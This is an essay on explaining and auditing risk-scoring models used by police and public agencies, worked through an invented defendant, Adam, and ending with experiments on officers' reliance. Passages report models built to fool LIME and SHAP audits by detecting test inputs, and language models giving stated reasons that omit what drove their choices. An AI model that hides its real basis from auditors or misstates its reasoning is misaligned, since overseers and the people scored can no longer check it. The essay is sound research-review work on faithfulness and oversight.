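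Free text falls between tables and pictures, because people can turn it into meaningful variables. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, using data that included written repair reports and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions, and processing the data again. The most accurate predictors it found were short models with meaningful variables. Spanish officers similarly convert text by hand when they turn a woman's account into answers on the VioGén questionnaire. A black-box language model could do this instead, and an officer could check each answer against the text, but anything the questions did not cover would be lost.

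### Are readable models easier to understand?

Giving up even a little accuracy for an interpretable model is pointless if officers understand it no better than a black box. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes, using two types of each. One task was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, and the other was to estimate house prices in King County, Washington, so that the county could decide where to send its tax assessors. They left out criminal justice because they studied only uses of prediction they considered ethical.

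Participants saw the profile of a student or a house and had to anticipate what the model would predict and identify the variable that mattered most to a prediction. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model, and people working with black boxes had the best results on both tasks. Extra information helped participants only if it did not confuse them. Many who saw a decision tree chose the variable at its top as the most important even when it was not, despite detailed instructions.

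This is a useful warning that people do not necessarily understand a model they can read. It does not show that the two kinds of model are equally useful to an officer, because someone who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. A person might correctly guess that software will rate a man as high risk because he has many arrests, but have no way of discovering that it counted one of them twice. Someone with the formula and the file can check, though perhaps nobody will, as OxRec's defects went unnoticed for a long time.

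### Would the difference change a decision?

AUC summarises how well a model ranks people across all possible thresholds, but a service uses only one or two. A difference in AUC between two models matters to an officer only if they place some people on different sides of a threshold that changes how she treats them. If one model gives a man a 21% risk of violence and another gives him 24%, he falls in OxRec's medium band whichever estimate is more accurate.

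Suppose a tax office can inspect 500 of 10,000 files. The 500 files that a black-box model ranks highest include 160 cases of fraud, and a readable model's top 500 include 150. The two lists share 400 files, which include 130 of the frauds, so the choice of model only affects which other 100 files are inspected. The black box's 100 include 30 frauds and the readable model's include 20. The black box thus finds 10 more frauds, and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged files that are fraudulent) is 32% instead of 30%.

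Whether finding 10 more cases justifies using a model that nobody can follow depends on the kind of case. A tax office might accept missing 10 frauds so that it can explain its inspections to the 350 people on the readable model's list who committed no fraud. A service that protects women from violent partners would be much less willing to miss 10 victims. It would also want to know whether the less readable model still finds more victims once officers have added what they know themselves.

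The example also shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy can select different people. Semenova and colleagues explain why such models tend to disagree more as outcomes become noisier. For 200 taxpayers, the choice of model decides whether they face an inspection, so a service should treat that choice as important even when the AUCs are close.

Models with similar overall accuracy can also differ at the threshold used to select cases. In the study by Bell and colleagues, the two kinds of model had similar overall accuracy, but the black boxes did better on a measure tied to limited resources, such as the share of correct flags among the top 25% of cases. This is the strongest evidence here for using a black box to choose cases for a fixed number of inspections. The data concerned schools and houses, so a fraud service would have to repeat the test on its own files.

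Mistakes in data entry can cancel a longer form's small advantage in accuracy. If staff get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 12% of forms with OxRec's 13 questions. Many of these mistakes will not change the result. But developers test every model on the same set of records, so their tests can miss the accuracy that a longer form loses in a busy office. An interpretable model with a long form would have the same problem, because the cause is the form's length.

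### Who should have to prove the gap?

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. This would force suppliers to try those methods and discourage half-hearted attempts, since a critic with access to the data could build a better interpretable model.

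In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) turn this into a legal argument about criminal cases in the United States. They use "glass box" to mean AI that people can fully interpret. They argue that judges have tolerated secret or unreadable systems partly because judges believe such systems are more accurate. If that belief is wrong, the government has little justification for limiting a defendant's right to examine the evidence. They want courts to presume in favour of a glass box and to make the government justify any exception.

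One of their examples is software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, concerns about its accuracy came to light, and the office stopped using it. In Pennsylvania, an appeals court refused to let independent scientists review similar software, reasoning that the company could not sell it if it were available for free. Both disputes were about secrecy, so they support disclosure but do not show that a simpler program would have analysed the DNA equally well.

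Garrett and Rudin go further and claim that black boxes perform "predictably worse" in criminal justice, because the data contain many errors that people can catch only if they understand the model. The Kentucky and Georgia comparisons do not support this, since XGBoost, a black box, came first in both. However, those comparisons tested models alone, while the claim is about models used by lawyers and judges.

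The presumption can stand even if black boxes are sometimes more accurate, because the government holds the records and chooses the supplier, so it is better placed than a defendant to measure the difference. It could present results for both kinds of model at the threshold where officers act, and say how many people the choice of model affects. It could easily show that a points table cannot match faces. The results from Broward County suggest that it would struggle to show that a points table could not replace a secret questionnaire that predicts reoffending.

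## How can a risk score be explained to an officer?

A service must decide what the officer sees on her screen, even if it requires an interpretable model. If it buys a black box, it must also choose a method of explaining the model. These methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same person.

Adam, who is invented, is 23, has three earlier arrests on file and once missed a court date. A tool estimates the chance that he will be arrested again within two years. It starts everyone at −3.0, then adds 0.8 for being under 25, 0.3 for each earlier arrest and 0.5 for a missed court date:

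−3.0 + 0.8 + (3 × 0.3) + 0.5 = −0.8

The result is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a model can add up its evidence. To turn the result into a probability, the software calculates 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.8), which is 0.31. Adam's risk is 31%, so the service supervises him more closely, as it does anyone at 25% or above.

His file also mistakenly counts one arrest twice, because two police stations recorded it. With the correct count of two arrests, his log-odds would be −1.1 and his probability 24.97%, just below the threshold. A good explanation should help an officer find that mistake.

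### Showing the whole calculation

With an interpretable model, the explanation can be the model itself. Multiplying Adam's weights by ten removes the decimals and gives a points table.

| Item | Points | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Each earlier arrest | 3 | 9 |
| Missed court date | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 22 |

A second table converts the total into a probability: 17 points means 21%, 19 points just under 25%, 20 points 27% and 22 points 31%. Closer supervision therefore starts at 20 points. An officer who sees nine points for three arrests can open the file, notice two entries with the same date and subtract three points. She then knows that the mistake changed how the service treats Adam. She can also see what the table leaves out, such as threats. This works only if the software follows the published table, and OxRec's software did not.

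The table doesn't show why Adam might be arrested. A missed court date adds five points because people in the old records who missed court were arrested more often. Adam may have been in hospital that day. Even if he wasn't, driving him to his next hearing wouldn't necessarily make a new arrest less likely.

Public bodies also need to explain risk scores to the people they score. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, a 2018 paper based on interviews with public-sector staff, a lead tax analyst valued transparent models for cases that must be explained to a taxpayer or that go to a tribunal. The analyst's team had sometimes justified a result by listing only the inputs and the output, and was not happy to keep doing so.

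Points tables are crude, though. On Adam's 25th birthday he loses eight points, and his estimated risk drops from 31% to 17%. An additive model with curves, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine from the Kentucky comparison, avoids such jumps. It replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so the contribution of age might fall gradually from 18 to 40, and a tenth arrest might add less to the score than a second arrest. The officer can add up the heights of the curves at Adam's values, but she will probably want the software to do the sum. She can still see how much a third arrest adds by comparing the curve's height at three arrests with its height at two. If the model also includes pairs of variables, such as age combined with missed court dates, she has to look up their contributions in a grid.

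A short rule list is the easiest model to explain, because one sentence can explain each person's prediction. If we count Adam's arrests as offences, the three-rule list for Broward County predicts a new arrest because he is between 21 and 23 and has two or three offences. Removing the duplicate record doesn't change the prediction, since two offences are enough. The officer can see this at once and needn't argue about that record. But the list doesn't show whether Adam is a typical case or only just meets the rule, which will stop applying to him when he turns 24.

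### Shapley values

A black-box model has no table that an officer could read. For tabular data, the usual substitute is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes as the most widely adopted method of its kind. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among that person's characteristics, using a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players who earned them together.

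The software starts with an average person and fills in Adam's characteristics one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because the order can affect these changes, it averages them over every possible order. Suppose that a quarter of the people the tool scores are under 25, that they have one earlier arrest on average, and that a fifth have missed a court date. The average log-odds are then −3.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −2.4, a probability of about 8%. Adam's model only adds up weighted characteristics, so the order makes no difference, and each contribution is the weight multiplied by Adam's value minus the average.

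| | Weight | Adam | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.6 |
| Earlier arrests | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Missed court date | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.4 |

Together the contributions come to 1.6, which takes the score from −2.4 to Adam's −0.8.

An officer can use these figures to decide which records to check first, provided the screen also shows the values the model used. She could find the duplicate from "Earlier arrests: 3 (+0.6)", but not from "Criminal history: +0.6", because she has no way of knowing that the figure should be +0.3.

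She could also easily misread the contributions because they depend on whom the service compares Adam with. In a youth team where everybody is under 25, the average for that item is 1, so the contribution of Adam's age is 0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0. She might conclude from the screen that his age played no part, although the model still adds 0.8 for it. Similarly, a man with one earlier arrest, the average number, gets a SHAP contribution of zero for his arrests, although the model would give him a lower score if he had none.

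When characteristics interact, a characteristic's contribution can also understate how much an error in it affects the score. Suppose another model adds 1.0 only if a person is under 25 and has missed a court date. SHAP can compare this person with someone to whom neither fact applies by adding the two facts one at a time. Whichever fact is added second receives the whole 1.0, so averaging the two orders gives each fact 0.5. But if the missed date turns out to be a clerical error, the score falls by the full 1.0.

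Bilodeau and colleagues generalized this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), proving that for sufficiently complex models, SHAP and some related methods can be no better than random guessing at revealing how a prediction would respond if a characteristic changed. SHAP can still be informative in some cases. For Adam's simple model, anyone who knows the averages can use the SHAP values to work out the weights. But an officer with a black box can't tell whether SHAP is informative for her model. To find out what would happen with two arrests, she should run the model again with two arrests.

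### LIME's straight line

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) reruns the model many times on made-up variations of Adam, such as a man with four arrests or one who never missed court. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the variations closest to Adam.

Adam's probability would be 25% with two arrests, 31% with three and 38% with four, so each arrest adds about six percentage points near his case. The missed date adds about ten points and being under 25 adds about 14. An officer could conclude that if one of the arrests were wrong, removing it would lower his probability to roughly 25%, close enough to the threshold to make the file worth opening. She couldn't tell which side of the threshold he would be on, because LIME's formula is an approximation. It fails completely for cases far from Adam's, and would give a man with 15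 arrests a probability of about 108%.

LIME and SHAP rank Adam's arrests differently because they measure different things. SHAP measures the combined effect of the two arrests Adam has above the average, and arrests tie for first place in its table. LIME measures the effect of one more or one fewer arrest, and this is the smallest of its three weights. Both results are correct, but an officer who sees only a ranked list of factors can't know why they differ. With a real black box, the two methods may also differ because one of them describes the model badly.

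Zocholl and colleagues call disagreement between explanation methods the major obstacle to using them in practice. They cite a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, which found that some practitioners respond by using several methods, while others favour one for its mathematical properties or out of personal preference. If a supplier may choose a method after seeing the results, it can pick the most flattering explanation. A service should therefore fix the method and the comparison group before anyone is scored. It should also describe on screen, in words, what each number measures.

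A dishonest supplier could also build a model that misleads the explanation method. Some of LIME's invented people are unlike anyone in the records, for instance a man who has missed a court date but has never been arrested. A model could detect such people and score them with a harmless formula, while scoring real people by where they live. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that this trick can hide a model's bias from both methods. It takes deliberate deceit, so it is a smaller everyday risk than a careless database query. Still, an auditor can't clear a secret model by looking only at its explanations, and should also test it on real files.

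### What would have changed the result?

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have produced a different result. Without the missed court date, Adam would have had a 21% risk and no extra supervision. According to Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, such an explanation must be valid, meaning that the result changes when the model is rerun with the changed input. It should also usually be minimal, meaning that it changes no more than necessary.

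Three single changes would take Adam below the threshold.

| Change | Points | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No missed court date | 17 | 21% |
| Two arrests instead of three | 19 | Just under 25% |
| Aged 25 or over | 14 | 17% |

This gives the officer a list of records to check. An error in Adam's date of birth, arrest history or court record would be enough on its own to change how the service treats him, so she should check all three. If the screen shows only the missed court date, as many designs would, she may confirm that entry with the court and never look at the arrests. It is better to show every change that would reverse the result on its own than to pick one.

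People also tend to read a counterfactual as advice. For *Sibyl* (2021), a project on machine learning in child welfare, researchers interviewed 19 screeners, the staff who assess reports about children. The screeners wanted to know how important each factor was and what steps the model took. They were also interested in what could be changed about a child to reduce the risk. A counterfactual describes how the score would change if the data were different, so it can't answer that last question. A change that lowers the score makes a child safer only if it also removes a cause of the danger.

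Even a correct reason may be of no use on its own. Suppose Adam had four arrests and 25 points. Deleting the missed date would leave him with 20 points and deleting one arrest would leave him with 22, so he would need both corrections to avoid closer supervision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied the same problem in rules for access to computer systems and American public benefits. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets over $100,000 and owns a suitable home, either of which would bar it. An explanation that cites only the assets is true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

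When a refusal has several reasons and each is sufficient on its own, a short proof shows that an explanation can lead to a different decision only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. In Arunkumar V's version of the American student aid rules, 3,246 of the 3,428 combinations of facts that led to a refusal involved two or more reasons. These are possible cases, and real ones may be simpler. Still, before telling a claimant to correct one entry, a fraud inspector should run the corrected file to check that the decision changes.

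### Past cases, pictures and documents

An officer may find it more natural to compare Adam with people whose outcomes she can look up. The software could show her the five past cases most similar to his. If she reads them, she may notice that the others were each arrested on three separate occasions, while two of Adam's arrests have the same date. She may also notice a difference the model ignores, for example that the others were all homeless and Adam is not.

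Five cases are far too few to confirm a probability. If people like Adam really have a 31% risk, about 16% of sets of five will contain nobody who was arrested again, and about 18% will contain three or more people who were. An officer who sees a set with no new arrests may think the score is far too high. The designer also has to define "similar". Matching on age and arrests could select different cases from matching on the type of offence, so the screen should name the characteristics used and give the result for the whole group.

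For pictures, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the output. Suppose police search with a still from a shop's camera, and the software returns Adam's custody photograph as a possible match. One way to make the heat map is to cover a small patch of the still, measure how far the match score falls, and repeat this across the image. If the score depends mainly on a baseball cap or a shelf in the background, the officer has good reason to distrust the match.

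Methods that cover or alter parts of the input work with any system, but they need a lot of computing. Tracing the output back through the model's internal values needs little computing but requires access to those values. A force that licenses a closed product may therefore be able to use only the slower methods.

The choice of explanation method affects what the officer sees. Zocholl and colleagues applied four methods to the same image, model and output, and got markedly different heat maps. Two methods altered the image and two traced the output back through the model, but even the maps within each pair visibly differed. When a map highlights something irrelevant, the fault may lie in the model, the explanation method or both. Heat maps are more useful to developers, who can look at many of them. The Europol paper includes maps for a pistol detector before and after retraining, and the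 earlier version had learned something meaningless.

A heat map also can't show that the record behind a picture is wrong. If the photograph filed under Adam's name shows his brother, the map will look just as convincing. The Fargo police couldn't have learned from a map that the face they were relying on came from a fake card.

An officer can learn what the inputs mean only from the tool's documentation. If it defines a missed court date as any hearing the person did not attend, she can ask whether Adam was in custody or in hospital. If it excludes dates missed in custody, and Adam was in a cell that day, she has found an error in his record that no bar chart would have shown. According to the 2018 interviews with public-sector staff, several public bodies already published the weights in their models or the importance of each variable. If the model is simple enough, documentation that includes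 the weights fully explains the score, because anyone with Adam's file can repeat the calculation.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it shows what the model computed. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, "Adam is high risk because of his repeated arrests" would sound right to most officers even if the model had relied on his postcode.

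Adam's points table is faithful because it is the model. Someone has to test whether any other explanation is faithful, and there are three main ways to do it. The simplest is to compare the explanation with a known calculation. If a supplier's method can't recover the contributions of +0.6, +0.6 and +0.4 from a model as simple as Adam's, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one. The simpler model that imitated XGBoost poorly in Georgia would have failed this kind of comparison.

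The second way to test an explanation is to change the input. If the explanation attributes the score to arrests, removing an arrest should lower the score, and changing something the explanation leaves out should have no effect. A tester can do this without seeing inside the model.

The third is to ask whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. An observer sees Adam's file and his score, then predicts the result for a similar man, once without the explanation and once with it. Suppose observers are right in 75% of cases without it and 80% with it. They have gained five of a possible 25 percentage points, or a fifth of the available improvement. The method needs well-chosen comparisons. If the second man is almost identical to Adam, an observer can repeat the first answer, and if he is very different, an explanation of Adam's score has little bearing on the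 second man's.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not show whether the score is right. If a file wrongly lists three arrests and the model uses that number, the explanation should show three arrests. Similarly, Zocholl and colleagues write that an accurate explanation can expose a limitation of the model and may then help to improve it. They also concede that no known method guarantees that an explanation fully reflects how a model works.

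### Explanations written by language models

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn any of these explanations into fluent prose. Someone can then check whether the prose is faithful by comparing it with the calculation it describes. A language model can also produce a score itself and then give reasons for it. Faithfulness means something different here, because the only calculation is inside the model and the reasons it writes are a separate output.

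Putting a SHAP table into words seems the safer use, but a language model given Adam's table might still write that his "repeated failure to attend court" was the main reason for his score. He missed one date, which contributed least to the score. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check for such mistakes. A language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. The check would catch both errors about Adam. It would probably miss a claim that he "has not learned from his arrests", because that adds a cause without changing a rank or a number.

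The mistakes may not affect everyone equally. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain decisions against 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. The predictive models behind these decisions had not used protected characteristics such as sex or race. The researchers sometimes disclosed these characteristics to the language models, sometimes withheld them and sometimes swapped them.

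They found two problems. Certain values in people's files led the language model to make plausible but false statements, and because those values were more common in some groups, so were the errors. When the model was told a person's group, it also explained less for some groups or described them more negatively, typically groups that have suffered discrimination or that stereotypes link with poor results. Using a more faithful language model removed the first disparity, and withholding group membership removed most of the second. None of the data came from policing, but a service that has kept race out of its risk model could reintroduce it through the written explanations.

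When a language model makes the judgement itself, its stated reasons can omit what influenced it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned sex. An officer reading any one of them would have found nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only when someone changes the input.

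More recent models do better than this example suggests, though not well enough for an officer to rely on a single explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The models' explanations of their own answers achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in predictions. They were also more informative than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

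But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observer models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by swerving. It did nothing, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In the test on predicting income, though, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed than when sex or race did. The observers were language models, so the results don't show how much a police officer would learn from the same text.

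Language models give worse counterfactuals. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models to predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then to alter the person's details so that the prediction would change. On the income task, the alterations changed the prediction 97% of the time on average, but they were often much larger than necessary. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. The equivalent for Adam would be "if he were 60 and had never been arrested", which is true but too large a change to be useful. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% of the alterations on the income task changed the prediction. An officer shouldn't rely on a counterfactual from a language model until someone has run the altered case to check that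 the score changes.

Some stated reasons are easier to check because they are claims about the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among short profiles and name what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific objections, the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. Rastogi also added facts that really were missing. In one run, this changed the models' choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not hold up with a second set of models. The profiles came from an encyclopedia-based quiz, and larger models may make fewer such errors. Even so, if software reports that Adam's file contains no proof of address, the officer should look for one in the file before acting on the report.

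Larger models help when a rule has several grounds for refusal. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models, up to Claude Opus 5.5, on explaining refusals made by a separate program. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that included at least one complete and correct reason, an applicant who changed everything the explanation cited would still have been refused. The most advanced models avoided this in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, but most of the stronger systems did noticeably worse when there were four or more reasons. Automatic reviewers that judged only whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation. A strong reviewer found the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the refusal.

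Researchers don't yet agree on how to test a language model's explanations of its own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable, partly because the same model can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's predictions worse. At a minimum, a tester should therefore repeat each question many times, as Matton and colleagues did with the nurses. When a service stores a single explanation in a case file, it records what the officer read, which is useful later, but not why the model produced its answer.

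Language models can also introduce errors before the score is calculated. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that they may be biased when they fill in offenders' risk assessment forms, and that their summaries may differ in emphasis depending on the subject's sex. If a language model reads two reports of one arrest, counts it twice and enters "3" on Adam's form, the points table will be applied to the wrong number. The officer can find the error only if each answer on the form links to the passage it came from.

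### What Dutch police employees wanted

Most of these methods come from computer scientists, who tend to value a complete account of the model. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues, 2024) reports different priorities among police employees in the Netherlands who worked with software that sorts texts into categories. They considered it very important for an explanation to be useful and easy to use, and less important for it to make the model interpretable or understandable.

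That preference is reasonable for someone with a queue of files. An officer handling Adam's case needs to know which entries to check, but doesn't need to know what log-odds are. Still, building only what users ask for is risky, because people can misread an explanation they find convenient. According to Zocholl and colleagues, the Dutch study found that people without a prior opinion sometimes misinterpreted an explanation and reached a decision that contradicted both the software's output and the explanation. An officer could similarly misread "Missed court date: +0.4" as a 40% risk, a 0.4% increase or a score out of one.

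According to the Europol paper, the study recommends keeping explanations simple, using ordinary language where possible, limiting the number of words and figures, and showing only one numerical measure. Developers should also test how users interpret each explanation and train them to read it. For Adam, a screen that follows this advice might read: "Of 100 people with this result, about 31 were arrested again within two years. Main reasons: three earlier arrests, age 23, one missed court date. Please check these entries against the file." An officer who finds an error could open the full points table with one click to see whether the error matters.

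There is little other evidence on what police users want. A student thesis written with the Dutch police's AI laboratory, *A User-Centered Explainable AI Visualization Study for Enhancing Decision Making*, tested a visual explanation on people who make decisions about public order. They could identify the characteristics that had influenced a risk classification, but did not fully understand the explanation. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) contrasts the positive views of AI in the study by Herrewijnen and colleagues with the mixed views that Dempsey and colleagues found among police officers. Whether officers like an explanation does not show whether it improves their decisions.

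### Choosing a method

The right explanation depends on who needs it and for what. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which draws on more than a hundred projects, recommends identifying the user and the goal before choosing the form of the explanation. In its running example, software scores police officers themselves on their risk of misconduct so that a department can offer counselling or training. The supervisor offering this help needs to know what might explain an officer's score, while a developer looking for faults in the data needs to see patterns across many scores.

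Zocholl and colleagues argue that people benefit most from an explanation when the system has wrongly flagged them, and that a fugitive whom the system misses is unlikely to ask for one. This holds for identity checks but not for victim protection. A woman whom VioGén rates as being at low risk has good reason to want to know why, and so does the officer who is about to send her home. Low scores should therefore also come with explanations, including a list of the answers that would have raised the score.

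| Method | Suitable tool | What an officer can use it for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table or rule list | Short questionnaires, such as those for bail or probation | Repeating the calculation and seeing whether a wrong record changes the result | Causes, or whether the software follows the table |
| Additive model with curves | Larger sets of records, such as tax files | Reading how much each entry adds at its present value | Causes, or whether an odd bend in a curve is an accident of the data |
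| SHAP | Black boxes that use data in columns | Deciding which entries to check first, if the screen shows their values | What would happen if an entry changed |
| LIME | Black boxes of any kind | Estimating the effect of small changes near this case | How the model treats very different people |
| Counterfactuals | Any tool with a threshold that someone can run again | Finding the entries on which the result depends | How to reduce the real risk |
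| Similar past cases | Tools with many comparable files | Noticing what is unusual about this person | A reliable probability, if there are only a few cases |
| Heat map | Face matching and other image tools | Checking whether the result depends on the background | Whether the match is right, or whose photograph is on file |
| Documentation | Every tool | Learning what each entry means and where the tool has been tested | Why this person got this score |
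| Text from a language model | Tools with a separate, recorded calculation | Reading a summary, after a check against that calculation | Its own reliability, however fluent it is |

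## Does an explanation reduce or increase overreliance?

If the screen lists Adam's three arrests, an officer can look them up and find that two police stations recorded the same one. She can also read "three earlier arrests", think he is likely to be arrested again, and accept the wrong score with more confidence. Researchers have to test explanations on people to find out which happens more often. The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) suggests that they seldom do, and tests on police officers are even rarer.

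### Dutch officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*Just like I thought*, 2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short cases each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the suspects had fled, and the officer chose one of two places on a map from which to help close off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of the two.

The researchers had learned from interviews with police which place officers would tend to prefer. For example, cash machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers expected to go to the place near the motorway. The software randomly recommended that place to some participants and the other place to the rest. Some participants also read a one-sentence reason, which was that robbery suspects often flee by the motorway or, for the other place, that the suspects could then not escape into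 the neighbouring town.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Across the 294 cases they completed, officers trusted advice more when it fitted police judgement (p = .003). Explanations made no significant difference to their trust (p = .328). If explanations had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

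Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. Agreement with police judgement raised trust by 0.38 points. With 124 officers, the researchers could rule out a large effect of explanations but not a modest one.

The experiment can't show whether explanations cause overreliance, because the researchers did not define where the suspects had really gone, and officers had sensible grounds for choosing either place. An officer who rejected the unexpected place may have corrected a bad recommendation or ignored a good one. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers can correct faulty software, and also that it will be hard to correct officers' biases with fair software. Both are reasonable extrapolations from the trust ratings, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone corrected an error.

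Trust was also only weakly related to what officers did. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended place. Judging by the published regression, officers followed the software roughly 58% of the time. If trust caused the choice, an explanation that added 0.13 points of trust would raise that rate to about 59%. Without any influence from the software, the rate should have been 50% or lower, since slightly more of the advice went against police judgement than with it, so the recommendations seem to have swayed some officers. The researchers had asked another group to choose without advice, which would have given a direct comparison, but they left that group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

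The explanations also gave officers nothing to look up. "Suspects often flee via the motorway" is a general statement about robbers, which an officer can only believe or disbelieve. The experiment therefore tested whether a reason persuades officers, but not whether an explanation helps them find a mistake.

### Retired officers and patrol areas

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, later ran an experiment with right and wrong answers. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online participants with no police experience. Serving officers had hesitated to take part because of the debate over the EU's AI Act.

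In each of eight rounds, participants decided where to send a patrol. They read notes like those an officer might keep, chose a crime hotspot on a map, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision within three minutes. Correct decisions earned ten points and wrong ones lost ten. One group saw only the AI's choice. The others also saw an explanation as text, a picture or both. The explanation gave a confidence score, a similar earlier case and the weight of factors such as past crime.

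No format made participants better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Lay participants found pictures, with or without text, more useful than no explanation, but the pictures did not increase their trust in the AI. The retired officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust (an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other formats) but did not make better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had warned that trust may show whether people intend to follow a system, while the goal is the right amount of trust.

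The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about officers. Twelve people were spread over four formats, about three per format, and Mehrotra and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference in trust. The AI was wrong in four of the eight rounds, so three officers saw 12 wrong recommendations between them. If one officer changed her mind about one recommendation, overreliance for that format would move by about eight percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, researchers would need nearly 400 people per format if each person saw one wrong score, and fewer if each person saw several.

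The lay study was better in this respect, with 45 people per format and 180 wrong recommendations. It could have detected a change of about 15 percentage points, but probably not a change of five points.

Participants may also have had no way to spot the errors. The researchers set the right answers by a fixed schedule rather than taking them from crime records. In two rounds, for instance, both the officer's experience of the area and the AI's data were poor, but the AI was right in one and the notes were right in the other. An explanation could help only if it contained some clue to the difference. The retired officers were right in about four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in about three, while someone who always followed the notes would have been right in five.

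The written comments are more informative about how people used the explanations. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's. One rejected the idea of training software to do police work. Explanations that were hard to follow increased reliance among 12 of the lay participants, who reported that they accepted the AI's answer in those cases because checking it was too much work.

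### Larger experiments with lay people

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran a test closer to a probation officer's work. They asked 150 online workers to predict whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years, and another 150 to predict people's incomes. A third of each group worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule naming the facts that were enough on their own to determine the prediction. Participants judged 50 people each and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

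When people predicted incomes, the AI's predictions, which were right 84% of the time, made them more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. When people predicted reoffending, the AI was right 69% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time, and neither the AI's predictions nor the explanations significantly improved people's accuracy.

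Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI. Explanations neither improved nor worsened this sense, and they did not noticeably slow participants down. People took a median of 18 minutes over 60 cases, including practice, so many may have only glanced at the rules. An officer with a long queue of files could well do the same.

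Hardly anyone did better than the AI they were given. Of the 100 people who had AI help predicting reoffending, ten who saw no explanations and three who saw them beat their AI. The difference could be due to chance, but these figures are not evidence that explanations help people improve on the AI's predictions.

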